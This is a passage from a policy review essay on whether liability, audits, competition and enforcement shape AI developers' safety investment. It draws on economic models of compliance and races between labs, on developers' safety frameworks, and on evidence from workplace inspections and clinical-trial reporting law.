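The first two terms are the costs of openness and mitigation. The chance of harm is 0.6 − m, so mitigation of 0.6 would prevent harm entirely, which is also the best outcome for society in this example. The chance that evidence emerges is v = 1 − e^(−a − w), which rises with openness and monitoring. A is the additional exposure from independent audits.

Once the vendor has reached the minimum openness needed to make the sale, further openness costs money and makes a penalty more likely, so the vendor goes no further. It increases mitigation only until a little more would cost as much as it saves in penalties. If nobody monitored the system and there were no independent audits, m would equal v. With a required minimum of 0.2, that is about 0.18, less than a third of what would be best for society. Burnat and Davidson call this outcome proxy compliance, in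 which the vendor meets every visible requirement but does too little to prevent harm. It is milder than pure paper compliance because the vendor takes some precautions.

The deployer could correct this by monitoring, but only if it can act on what it finds. When switching vendors is very costly, the deployer cannot credibly threaten to leave, so it monitors less. In the example, a large reduction in switching costs raises mitigation from 0.23 to 0.33 and lowers the chance of harm from 0.37 to 0.27.

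Independent audits have a larger effect because the vendor does not control them. In the example, an A of about 0.42 is enough to raise mitigation to 0.6, however costly it is to switch. Mandatory incident reporting also adds to the vendor's exposure, in proportion to the share of incidents that reach the regulator in usable form. Liability for outcomes adds to it even if the vendor has kept its system closed to inspection.

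This last result is consistent with the case for liability, but it comes from a model in which the vendor can be made to pay for harm without evidence that the vendor controls. Real claimants usually need some of that evidence. Burnat and Davidson note that even Europe's revised rules on strict product liability require claimants to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two.

Documentation also matters more in the model than people who hold the paperwork view usually assume. A higher required minimum of openness leads the vendor to do more mitigation, because openness produces evidence. In the numerical example, raising the minimum from 0.2 to about 0.92 would have the same effect as the audits. A requirement that strict would involve giving outsiders real access, not just publishing a summary. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet estimated the model's effects from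 the behavior of real companies.

Audits can become a formality. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (2026), by the same two researchers, simulates companies that try to mislead an auditor over twelve rounds of reporting. A company that knows the audit dates can report honestly on those dates and exaggerate on the others. A secret, random schedule prevents this. A company can also hide an exaggeration by reporting on fewer cases. Suppose it claims that a filter catches 40 percent of dangerous requests when the true figure is 35 percent. With 1,000 cases, the auditor's margin of error is about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect the exaggeration. With 100 cases, the margin is almost 10 points, which is too large to detect it. The simulation identifies weaknesses in audit rules but cannot show how often companies exploit them.

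### When candor creates evidence

If openness makes a penalty more likely, the threat of liability may discourage companies from looking for problems or writing them down. California's complaint against OpenAI, for instance, uses the company's own count of its testing incidents.

Suppose a flaw has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damages and would cost $30 million to fix. The expected harm is $50 million, so the company ought to fix it. Suppose also that, under negligence, victims would win 20 percent of the time if nobody at the company had noticed the flaw, and 80 percent of the time if an internal report had described it and the company had done nothing. A company that doesn't look for the flaw expects to pay $10 million. A company that looks and finds it expects to pay $40 million if it ignores it, so it spends $30 million on the fix. Looking therefore leaves the company $20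 million worse off, before counting the cost of the test.

Strict liability removes this advantage if victims can prove their case without the internal report. The company then expects to pay 50 whether or not it knew about the flaw, so it has good reason to look for it. A court applying negligence could get the same result by treating the failure to test as careless. How much liability discourages candor therefore depends on the legal rule and on what courts infer from a company's failure to test.

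California's AB 2013, which took effect at the start of 2026, is a current example. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted works or personal information. A developer that answers fully may help copyright owners and privacy claimants sue it. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer might rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it, so the state would probably have to use its general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private claimants would have to show that the missing disclosure itself had cost them money, and could not collect penalties.

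The companies' responses fit this argument only partly. OpenAI published a short, general description of its sources. Google also published a brief statement, covering all its generative AI services at once, but admitted that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law, arguing that it exposed trade secrets and compelled speech. All four faced similar legal risks, so fear of lawsuits cannot explain why their responses differed. Developers may also have been vague because they want to keep their methods from competitors, and because legislators had weakened the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" during the bill's passage.

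Weak enforcement can also leave disclosures inaccurate. When the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food in 1994, it found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court orders over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues expect AI disclosures to be even harder to check, because outsiders usually cannot tell from a finished model what data went into it.

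### Uncertain rules and stronger privacy staff

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan were more hopeful about vague law in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011). They interviewed nine leading corporate privacy officers in the United States and found that uncertainty about what the FTC would punish next had strengthened the officers' position inside their companies. Executives had more reason to listen to a specialist when they could not be sure that a standard policy would satisfy the regulator.

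Burnat and Davidson's model suggests why this might work. Their vendor stops at the required minimum because it knows where the minimum is. A vendor that didn't know would have a reason to aim higher, much as companies in Shavell's theory take extra care when they can't predict how a court will judge them. Uncertainty helps only if the company believes that somebody will enforce the rule, because otherwise a vague rule makes it easier for the company to do little.

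Waldman agrees that privacy professionals gain a place in senior decisions by stressing the danger of fines, but he doubts how far their influence reaches. *Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman, 2018) built on Bamberger and Mulligan's research by interviewing the engineers who design products. Many of the engineers had a narrower idea of privacy than the privacy officers did, made decisions case by case, and often put speed and efficiency first. The two sets of interviews are compatible, since a privacy office can gain status without changing the product. Bamberger and Mulligan also chose leading officers, who were likely to work at companies that took privacy more seriously than most.

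Another reply is that paperwork can build real capacity. A company that appoints a safety officer to satisfy a regulator now has an employee whose job is to notice problems, and an incident log kept for lawyers may also help engineers. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, points out that handing legal duties to managers is not always harmful.

Employment law offers some evidence about when enforcement helps. Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little to improve the position of women and minorities. Agreements that set goals and deadlines for hiring or promoting them, and held the employer accountable for the results, did increase their numbers in management.

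That difference matters for AI because a lack of clear outcome measures is one cause of symbolic compliance, according to *Let's Talk* (2019), an essay applying Edelman's theory to financial regulation. A regulator can count the women an employer has promoted but not the catastrophes a developer has prevented. It would have to set goals for something more frequent, such as unauthorized actions by AI agents, and count those itself instead of relying on the developer's reports.

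## The view that competition matters more and weak rules can backfire

Both earlier views depend on what a developer expects to pay if it neglects safety. A third view is that rivals and customers largely determine safety spending, so fines and lawsuits change it only slightly. Some economists and computer scientists add that a safety rule aimed at the wrong company can leave a product less safe than it would be with no rule.

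### Why a developer may not slow down alone

In its safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026), Anthropic argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on what every frontier developer does, so the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while the others went ahead. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

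An invented example shows why each lab might hurry even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Two labs each expect to earn 100. Being careful costs a lab 10, and a careful lab also loses 30 in sales to a hasty rival. Each hasty lab causes accidents that cost both labs 10.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A careful lab earns | 90 | 50 |
| A hasty lab earns | 120 | 80 |

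A lab earns 30 more by being hasty, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore hurry and earn 80 each, although each would earn 90 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Care costs only 10 of that 30, so most of the temptation comes from the sales a lab would win or lose.

OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 counts against the strongest form of the argument, because it paused training while Anthropic continued. But OpenAI paused training on its newest models only briefly, so it may have given up little of its lead.

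Governments can reason in the same way about rival countries. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by removing safety rules that might slow its AI industry. Abiri argues instead that a race without safeguards endangers every country in it.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both included the race argument in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, allows the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor develops or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards would then prevent less harm, because people could misuse the competitor's system instead. OpenAI must first confirm what the competitor has done. It must also judge that reducing its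 safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards, but the company itself decides whether it has met them. If several developers adopted similar clauses, one careless competitor could give all of them a reason to lower their safeguards.

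Anthropic's policy has changed more. The first version, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026) that Anthropic used to promise strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them. Since the revision of February 2026, it promises less and will add some stronger safeguards only if other developers do the same or if it has a clear lead. For example, protecting models from theft by foreign governments became a recommendation for the whole industry.

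Anthropic also dropped its implied commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) quotes an executive saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." But Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, notes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

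These documents are good evidence that developers think about rivals when they plan safety work, but weaker evidence that competition has reduced that work. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, and promised to try to match a competitor's more effective ones where the cost was comparable. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Anthropic also had another reason for the change. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a model dangerous, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company that withdraws a promise also has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors.

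Neither clause can release a developer from a legal duty. Anthropic deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. OpenAI likewise wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* and continues to use its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A developer can therefore relax its voluntary safeguards when a rival does, but it would risk a penalty if it did the same with its legal duties.

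### What business customers pay for

Competition can increase safety spending if customers want safer products. Car companies once doubted that customers did. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Arbel (2026) recalls that Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no competitive advantage. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, made it standard nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars, and became famous for safety.

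*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses. For example, the businesses could be travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The agencies, not the provider, would then face the fines or the damage to their reputation. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because a safer model saves the agencies money and they will pay more for it.

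The provider moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can add safety training with its own data before it competes for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / N^β

where N is the total safety training behind its chatbot, b is the part of the cost that training can reduce, and β is how quickly training reduces it. The remaining cost, a, would be there even with perfect training. N adds the agency's own training to the provider's, which counts for less because it is less relevant to the agency's work.

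Each agency trains until N reaches a target that depends on the cost of accidents and the cost of training. Suppose β is 1 and the target is 10. If the provider supplies 4, the agency adds 6, and if the provider supplies 7, the agency adds 3. Larger fines increase b, but the target rises less than proportionally, so fines would have to quadruple b to double the target to 20. The agencies would do all the additional training, because the provider is paid for the training it saves them, and fines do not change what that training costs.

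Competition encourages the agencies to invest because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win business from the others. Each agency therefore trains more than would be most profitable for the industry as a whole. With five agencies selling moderately similar services, the target is about 50 percent above that level under Tsoy's formulas. But competition also reduces profits, so each agency has less to gain from safety, and in the model additional competitors lower the target.

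The provider is more likely to do too little training, because the training benefits every agency but the provider receives only part of that benefit in fees. If it receives half, it may do only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry.

In this model, audits don't increase total training if they require less of the provider than the provider and agencies already supply together. Suppose the provider supplies 4 units and the agencies supply 6. If auditors require 7 from the provider, the agencies cut their share to 3 and the total stays at 10. Requiring 12 from the provider would raise the total to 12. But stricter requirements and larger fines both reduce profits, which could lead the agencies not to use AI or the provider to leave the market.

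Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with reliable audits and fines large enough to make companies obey. The model therefore cannot show whether companies would comply only on paper. It also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only errors that companies can reduce with more training data. Market pressure should work best against such errors, because the businesses that buy an AI system suffer when it fails. Those buyers have much less reason to pay to protect strangers from a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

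### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study what happens when a rule applies to only one of the companies behind a product. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their paper in July 2026. In their model, a model maker such as OpenAI builds a general-purpose system and an application company adapts it, for instance to summarize doctors' notes. In the simplest version, the companies choose only how safe to make the product:

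1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one company or both.
2. The companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The model maker brings the system to a safety level g, which costs it g².
4. The application company raises safety to a final level s, which costs it (s − g)².
5. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the revenue equals s.

If the companies share the revenue equally, the model maker's profit is s/2 − g² and the application company's is s/2 − (s − g)². Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's final safety is 0.50.

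Now suppose the regulator requires the application company to reach at least 0.40, which the product already exceeds. The model maker knows that the application company must deliver 0.40 even if it receives a system with no safety work. By contributing nothing, the model maker saves 0.0625 in costs and loses only 0.05 in revenue. The application company raises its contribution from 0.25 to 0.40, which doesn't make up for the 0.25 that the model maker has withdrawn.

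| Rule | Model maker contributes | Application company contributes | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Application company must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Application company must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model maker must reach 0.50 and application company 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

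Laufer and colleagues worked out the first and last cases, and the other two apply their formulas to different floors. Without a rule, the model maker could not gain by contributing nothing, because the application company would still add only 0.25 and revenue would fall by half. A floor of 0.60 makes the product safer, but the model maker still leaves nearly all the work to the application company, which makes no profit.

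When suitable floors apply to both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. A promise alone would not achieve this. Once the model maker had contributed 0.50, the application company would profit most by stopping at 0.75, earning 0.31 instead of 0.25. The model maker would then earn only 0.125, less than with no agreement, so it would not invest. An enforced rule lets each company rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

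Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak floor on the application company will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, provided each gets a share. A weak floor is one at or below the level of safety the companies would reach anyway. The proof does not show that the effect is large. In the example, only floors between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire, so the product loses at most a quarter of its safety. The loss can be greater when the model maker takes a larger share of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues report that a rule on the model maker alone does not backfire in the fuller version of the model, where the companies also choose how well the product performs.

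Tsoy finds no backfiring, and attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their model's simpler costs and less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of moves may also matter. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies divide the revenue before the model maker does its safety work, so the model maker keeps its share even if it contributes nothing. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee afterward, so a model maker that does less safety work cannot charge as much. If the order explains the difference, weak rules are most likely to backfire where business customers cannot judge an AI model's safety before they agree on a price.

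All of this is theory. Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East, 2026) that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. It also assumes that companies comply with every floor. The European Union's AI Act places duties on both model makers and application companies, so it isn't the kind of one-sided rule that backfires most readily in the model.

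Weak rules might also backfire politically by letting politicians claim that they have already dealt with the problem. Such rules might instead make stronger ones more acceptable. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers both possibilities and finds no clear evidence either way.

### Rewards instead of penalties

Arbel would rather reward developers for safety work than punish them for neglecting it. He argues that rewards are more realistic at a time when the US government opposes most AI regulation, and that nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to write very good rules. He proposes tax credits for safety research, tax reductions for customers who buy certified systems, preference in government purchasing, and public awards.

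Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for these diseases in the following decades. The companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI developers' spending needs to be redirected in the same way, and says that OpenAI gave its safety team only 1 to 2 percent of its computing power after publicly promising 20 percent.

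In the example of the two labs, a tax credit of 10 would cover the cost of being careful, but a lab would still earn 20 more by being hasty. The credit would have to exceed 30 to make up for both the cost and the lost sales. Arbel's tax reduction for customers addresses this problem more directly, because it would help careful labs keep their sales. It could also influence foreign developers that want to sell in the United States.

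The main difficulty, as Arbel acknowledges, is distinguishing safety research from capability research. Models often score better on safety tests simply because they have become more capable. He replies that disguising capability research to collect a modest subsidy would make little sense, because developers already have strong reasons to fund it. But a developer could claim the credit, without disguising anything, for work it had already planned, and the government would pay without getting any additional safety. Arbel would use audits to check such claims, so rewards, like penalties, depend on reliable inspection.

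His evidence for awards is also uncertain. US workplaces that earn recognition in a voluntary safety program have injury rates about 50 percent below their industry's average. But the program recognizes workplaces that already meet its standards, so many may have been safer before they joined.

### Penalties that apply to every rival

The race argument is strongest against a penalty that only one company faces. If both labs in the example expected to pay more than 30 for being hasty, each would do better by being careful, whatever the other did. Each would then earn 90 instead of 80 and pay no penalty. Equally large rewards for being careful would have the same effect on the labs' choices, but they would cost the government more than 60 in total.

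The penalty must exceed a lab's full gain from being hasty, which includes the sales it would win as well as the 10 it saves by neglecting safety. It must also apply to both labs. If only one faces it, that lab becomes careful and earns 50, while its hasty rival earns 120. Enforcement would then make one lab safer but move business to the hasty one. This could happen if the rival were in another country, or if regulators had the resources to pursue only one company.

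Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from its own version of the race argument. It says the best solution is probably for outside bodies to judge the safety of all relevant frontier developers, with similar rules in different countries. Williams and Freund argue that the company should therefore campaign harder for regulation than it does. They quote Karnofsky's answer that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely." If competition is the main obstacle, rules that cover a whole industry should change companies' behavior more than a lawsuit against one of them.

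## Whether firms change before they are punished: workplace inspections and drug-trial reporting

Workplace safety provides a cleaner test of deterrence than AI does because inspectors visit some firms and not others, sometimes at random, and researchers can count the injuries that follow. In the US, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety standards and fines employers who break them, and some states run their own equivalents. A 2017 draft of Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* reports that federal and state inspectors made 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces that must follow the rules. Most employers therefore face only the threat of an inspection in any given year.

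### Random inspections in California

Simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces would be misleading. Inspectors often go where someone has complained or had an accident, so the workplaces they visit tend to be more dangerous already. Injury rates also tend to fall after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes, so an inspection prompted by the rise could wrongly get credit for the fall.

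A California program allowed a fairer comparison. From 1996 to 2006, the state's agency, Cal/OSHA, inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 that were not randomly inspected. Each comparison firm came from the same industry and region as an inspected one, and when several firms qualified, the researchers chose the one closest in number of employees. Levine described the results to a congressional subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012).

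They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for OSHA, because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs. In the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Anyone relying on the logs could have concluded that enforcement had made work more dangerous. A law that made AI developers record more incidents could similarly appear to have made AI more dangerous.

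After the inspections, annual injuries at the inspected firms fell 9.4 percent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers detected no loss of jobs, pay or sales, and inspected firms were no more likely to go out of business. However, the sales estimate was imprecise, with a range from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 9 percent.

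The comparison in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* was not fully random. According to the Department of Labor's review, the researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had picked for inspection but not the full list it had picked them from, so they had to build a comparison group by matching. That group may have included firms that Cal/OSHA had picked but never visited. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate and were reassured that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

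The same three researchers later studied a federal program that chose workplaces for inspection by lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the work, describes 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Most had injury rates two to four times the national average. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over the year of the inspection and the next three years. At the workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the reduction was 4 percent. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100, so the result narrowly misses the usual 5-in-100 threshold for statistical significance.

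The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger figure of 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection over five years, a reduction of 9 percent. Part of the difference comes from the longer period. Another part probably comes from the comparison group, because within three years inspectors also visited 24 percent of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected. Those visits would make the two groups look more alike and hide some of the benefit.

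An effect of 4 to 9 percent is modest, but each inspection cost OSHA only about $3,400. Even at the lower estimate of 0.8 injuries prevented per inspection, the agency spent about $4,250 for every serious injury it prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

These studies can show only specific deterrence, a change in firms that an inspector has visited. Levine told the subcommittee that his method does not measure how the threat of an inspection affects other workplaces. If that threat also made the comparison firms more careful, the study would understate the inspection system's total effect.

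The inspected firms may have improved for reasons other than fear of punishment. Levine mentions that an inspector may also supply information or make managers more aware of hazards, and his estimates fit this explanation. He calculated that an inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, mostly in indirect costs such as lost production. These savings may be overstated, because they rely on executives' guesses about indirect costs. If the estimate is roughly right, many firms had been losing money by neglecting safety, and they needed someone to point out the problem more than they needed a fine. But if inspections work largely by informing managers, the result may not carry over to frontier AI, where inspectors would usually know less about the hazards than the developer's own engineers.

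### Press releases about other firms

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's publicity about violations to observe general deterrence, the effect of enforcement on firms that the regulator has not acted against.

Until 2009, OSHA's regional offices mostly decided for themselves when to tell the press about an employer's violations. That May, headquarters set a common rule that they would issue a press release when the fines from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not announce the rule publicly, so employers and inspectors had little reason to argue fines down below the threshold to avoid publicity. A workplace with $39,000 in fines is probably much like one with $41,000, but only the second was likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson compared workplaces just above and just below the threshold by looking at what happened next at other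 workplaces nearby in the same industry.

*One press release OSHA violations yields compliance equal 210 inspections*, from Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, reports that after a press release about an employer's OSHA violations, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometers. It reports smaller effects up to 50 kilometers away. Nearby workplaces also had fewer of the deaths and serious injuries that trigger an inspection. The drop in deaths and injuries bears on the dispute over paper compliance, because an employer can correct some violations by improving its records, but better records alone do not prevent injuries.

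Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. His 2017 draft put the number at 40 or more, so the exact figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. In lecture slides from 2022, also titled *Regulation by Shaming*, he reports that workplaces within 50 kilometers improved about three quarters as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected them all.

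Workplace inspections seem to reduce violations more than they reduce serious injuries. According to studies that Johnson's draft cites, an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28 to 48 percent. In the federal lottery, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4 to 9 percent. These figures cover different workplaces and periods, so the gap is only approximate. But it suggests that many of the violations employers correct were not causing serious injuries, or that most serious injuries have causes an inspector doesn't find. A regulator that counted only violations would overestimate how well its inspections protect workers several times over.

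Employers near a publicized offender do not seem to have responded mainly to the fine. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong. Johnson concludes that employers feared what their workers would do with the news, such as demanding safer conditions or higher pay for dangerous work. Customers could matter too. Starbucks stopped buying from a maker of flavorings a week after a press release about the company. A former head of OSHA recalled hearing from company lawyers that their clients worried more about a press release than about a fine.

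Being reminded that OSHA could fine them was not enough to change what managers did, because managers in places with weak unions could read the same kind of news and their workplaces showed no improvement. The legal threat worked where someone else could add to the pressure. Frontier AI developers have few unionized employees, but they depend on researchers whom competitors would gladly hire, and those researchers may be able to apply similar pressure.

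All these press releases reported a large fine, so Johnson's result does not show that publicity would work without penalties. Research on pollution suggests that it might not. A 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward, cited in Johnson's draft, found that US Environmental Protection Agency inspections that ended in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while those without one had no detectable effect on other firms.

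### A reporting law whose fines nobody has paid

The rules on publishing drug trials are the opposite case, because they carry a large penalty that the regulator has never imposed. Companies have a reason to publish trials in which their drug worked and withhold the others. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) summarizes earlier research on drugs for depression, anxiety and psychosis. That research found that nearly all trials with positive results had appeared in journals, while 80 to 90 percent of those with negative or unclear results had either never appeared or appeared in a form that misleadingly suggested success.

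The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov. The sponsor, which is the company, university or agency responsible for the trial, generally has one year after researchers finish collecting data on the main outcome. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine sponsors that miss this deadline. The maximum fine was originally $10,000 a day and had risen with inflation to $14,724 per study per day by 2025, or about $5.4 million for a year's delay.

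For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the law covered. A detailed regulation settled most of these disputes in 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers all 4,209 trials that could be identified from public records as having results due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 2,686 of them (63.8 percent), including 1,722 (40.9 percent) on time, and had reported none for the other 1,523. The share reported on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

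Companies had about three times the odds of reporting trial results on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had, after accounting for other differences between trials. Sponsors with many trials reported on time far more often than those with few. The US government did worst, reporting 31.4 percent of its own trials on time.

Sponsors did respond to the deadline. Submissions rose sharply as the one-year deadline approached, especially among companies. But among overdue trials, those sponsored by companies were more likely than those sponsored by universities to stay unreported. One possible reason is that the companies that missed the deadline were the least willing to report, and nobody was being fined for further delay. DeVito and colleagues attribute the poor compliance to a lack of enforcement. Their figures fit that explanation, but they had no comparison group of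 sponsors that faced real enforcement. The figures also don't explain why two fifths of trials met the deadline under a law that had never produced a fine.

In Becker's theory, a fine of $5.4 million deters nobody if there is no chance of collecting it. The chance of an FDA fine has been small. The FDA can first send a pre-notice, a letter that gives the sponsor 30 days to correct a possible violation. If the sponsor doesn't correct it, the FDA can issue a formal notice, which states that the sponsor has broken the law and gives it another 30 days before a fine is possible. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, counted 232 pre-notices between 2013 and April 2026. A July 2026 copy of the FDA's list of formal notices, *ClinicalTrials.gov - Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, has eight entries and no fines.

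| Step | What the sponsor receives | How often the FDA has used it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | An email asking for voluntary compliance | More than 2,200 recipients in March 2026 |
| Pre-notice | A letter allowing 30 days to correct a possible violation | 232 from 2013 to April 2026 |
| Formal notice | A finding that the sponsor has broken the law | 8 from 2021 to July 2026 |
| Fine | A bill of up to $14,724 per trial per day | None |

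*FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency wrote to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026. If both letters were formal notices, the total is now ten. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial* (2026), by the campaign group TranspariMED, was updated in November and still puts the number of fines at zero.

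The process has also been slow. In a pre-notice, the FDA asks for a correction within 30 days. Its lists give the dates of both letters for seven of the eight formal notices, and those seven came between about nine months and more than two years after the pre-notice. One company, Acceleron, finished a trial in June 2017, received a pre-notice in July 2020 and ignored it until April 2021, when the FDA sent its first ever formal notice.

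### What the letters achieved

Most sponsors that received a pre-notice from the FDA seem to have acted quickly. Reshma Ramachandran of Yale and her colleagues obtained the pre-notices sent between 2013 and April 2021 through a freedom of information request. Of the 58, 57 concerned missing results. *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements* (Craven, 2021) reports that the median time from pre-notice to submission of the results was 22 days.

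That is a striking response from sponsors that had already missed a legal deadline, in some cases by years. Few of them would have submitted within the same three weeks without a letter. But the FDA did not choose the recipients at random. It sent one wave of letters in 2013 and 2014 and another starting in 2020, and it sent none to federal agencies, the group with the worst record. Ramachandran found no clear logic in the selection. If the FDA favored sponsors that it could easily reach or that had results ready to submit, the 22-day figure would overstate the letters' effect. The small number of formal notices also does not prove that nearly everyone else complied. According to the FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*, the agency may close a case for other reasons, such as the company no longer existing.

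A pre-notice is both a threat and a reminder. In 2026 Marty Makary, then the head of the FDA, accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who advise such companies, think deliberate concealment is the exception and that sponsors more often miss deadlines because staff leave or nobody knows whose job it is to report. A sponsor hiding a failed trial would respond to a letter only if it took the threat seriously, while one that had merely forgotten to report would respond to any letter.

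The FDA's next step could help separate these explanations. On March 30, 2026, it sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily before it considered further action. The FDA said that sponsors had posted no results for 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law (*FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Trial Results*, 2026). It later told the magazine *Undark* that it had used automated emails to get the most out of its existing resources, because formal cases require staff to review each trial individually.

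If pre-notices worked mainly as reminders, these emails should have worked nearly as well. If sponsors were responding to the threat, the emails should have worked much less well, because they were sent in bulk by an agency that had never fined anyone. The FDA has not published how many recipients then submitted their results. TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and check. Its founder, Till Bruckner, expects hundreds of results to appear, because he has seen similar reminders work in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor who had petitioned the FDA to impose fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive." Even a complete count would leave some doubt about the emails' effect, because the agency wrote to everyone on its list instead of starting with a random half, which left no comparison group of similar sponsors.

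Reporting may have improved since DeVito and colleagues did their count. In September 2019, sponsors had posted no results for 36 percent of the trials whose results were due. For 2026, the FDA's figure is about 30 percent, and the figure from an independent tracking tool cited by TranspariMED is 21.5 percent. The three figures use different methods to decide which trials the law covers. Many trials have also been due for longer than any had been in 2019, so late sponsors have had more time to catch up, and the missing share could fall even if no sponsor had become more punctual.

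### Hiring people to comply

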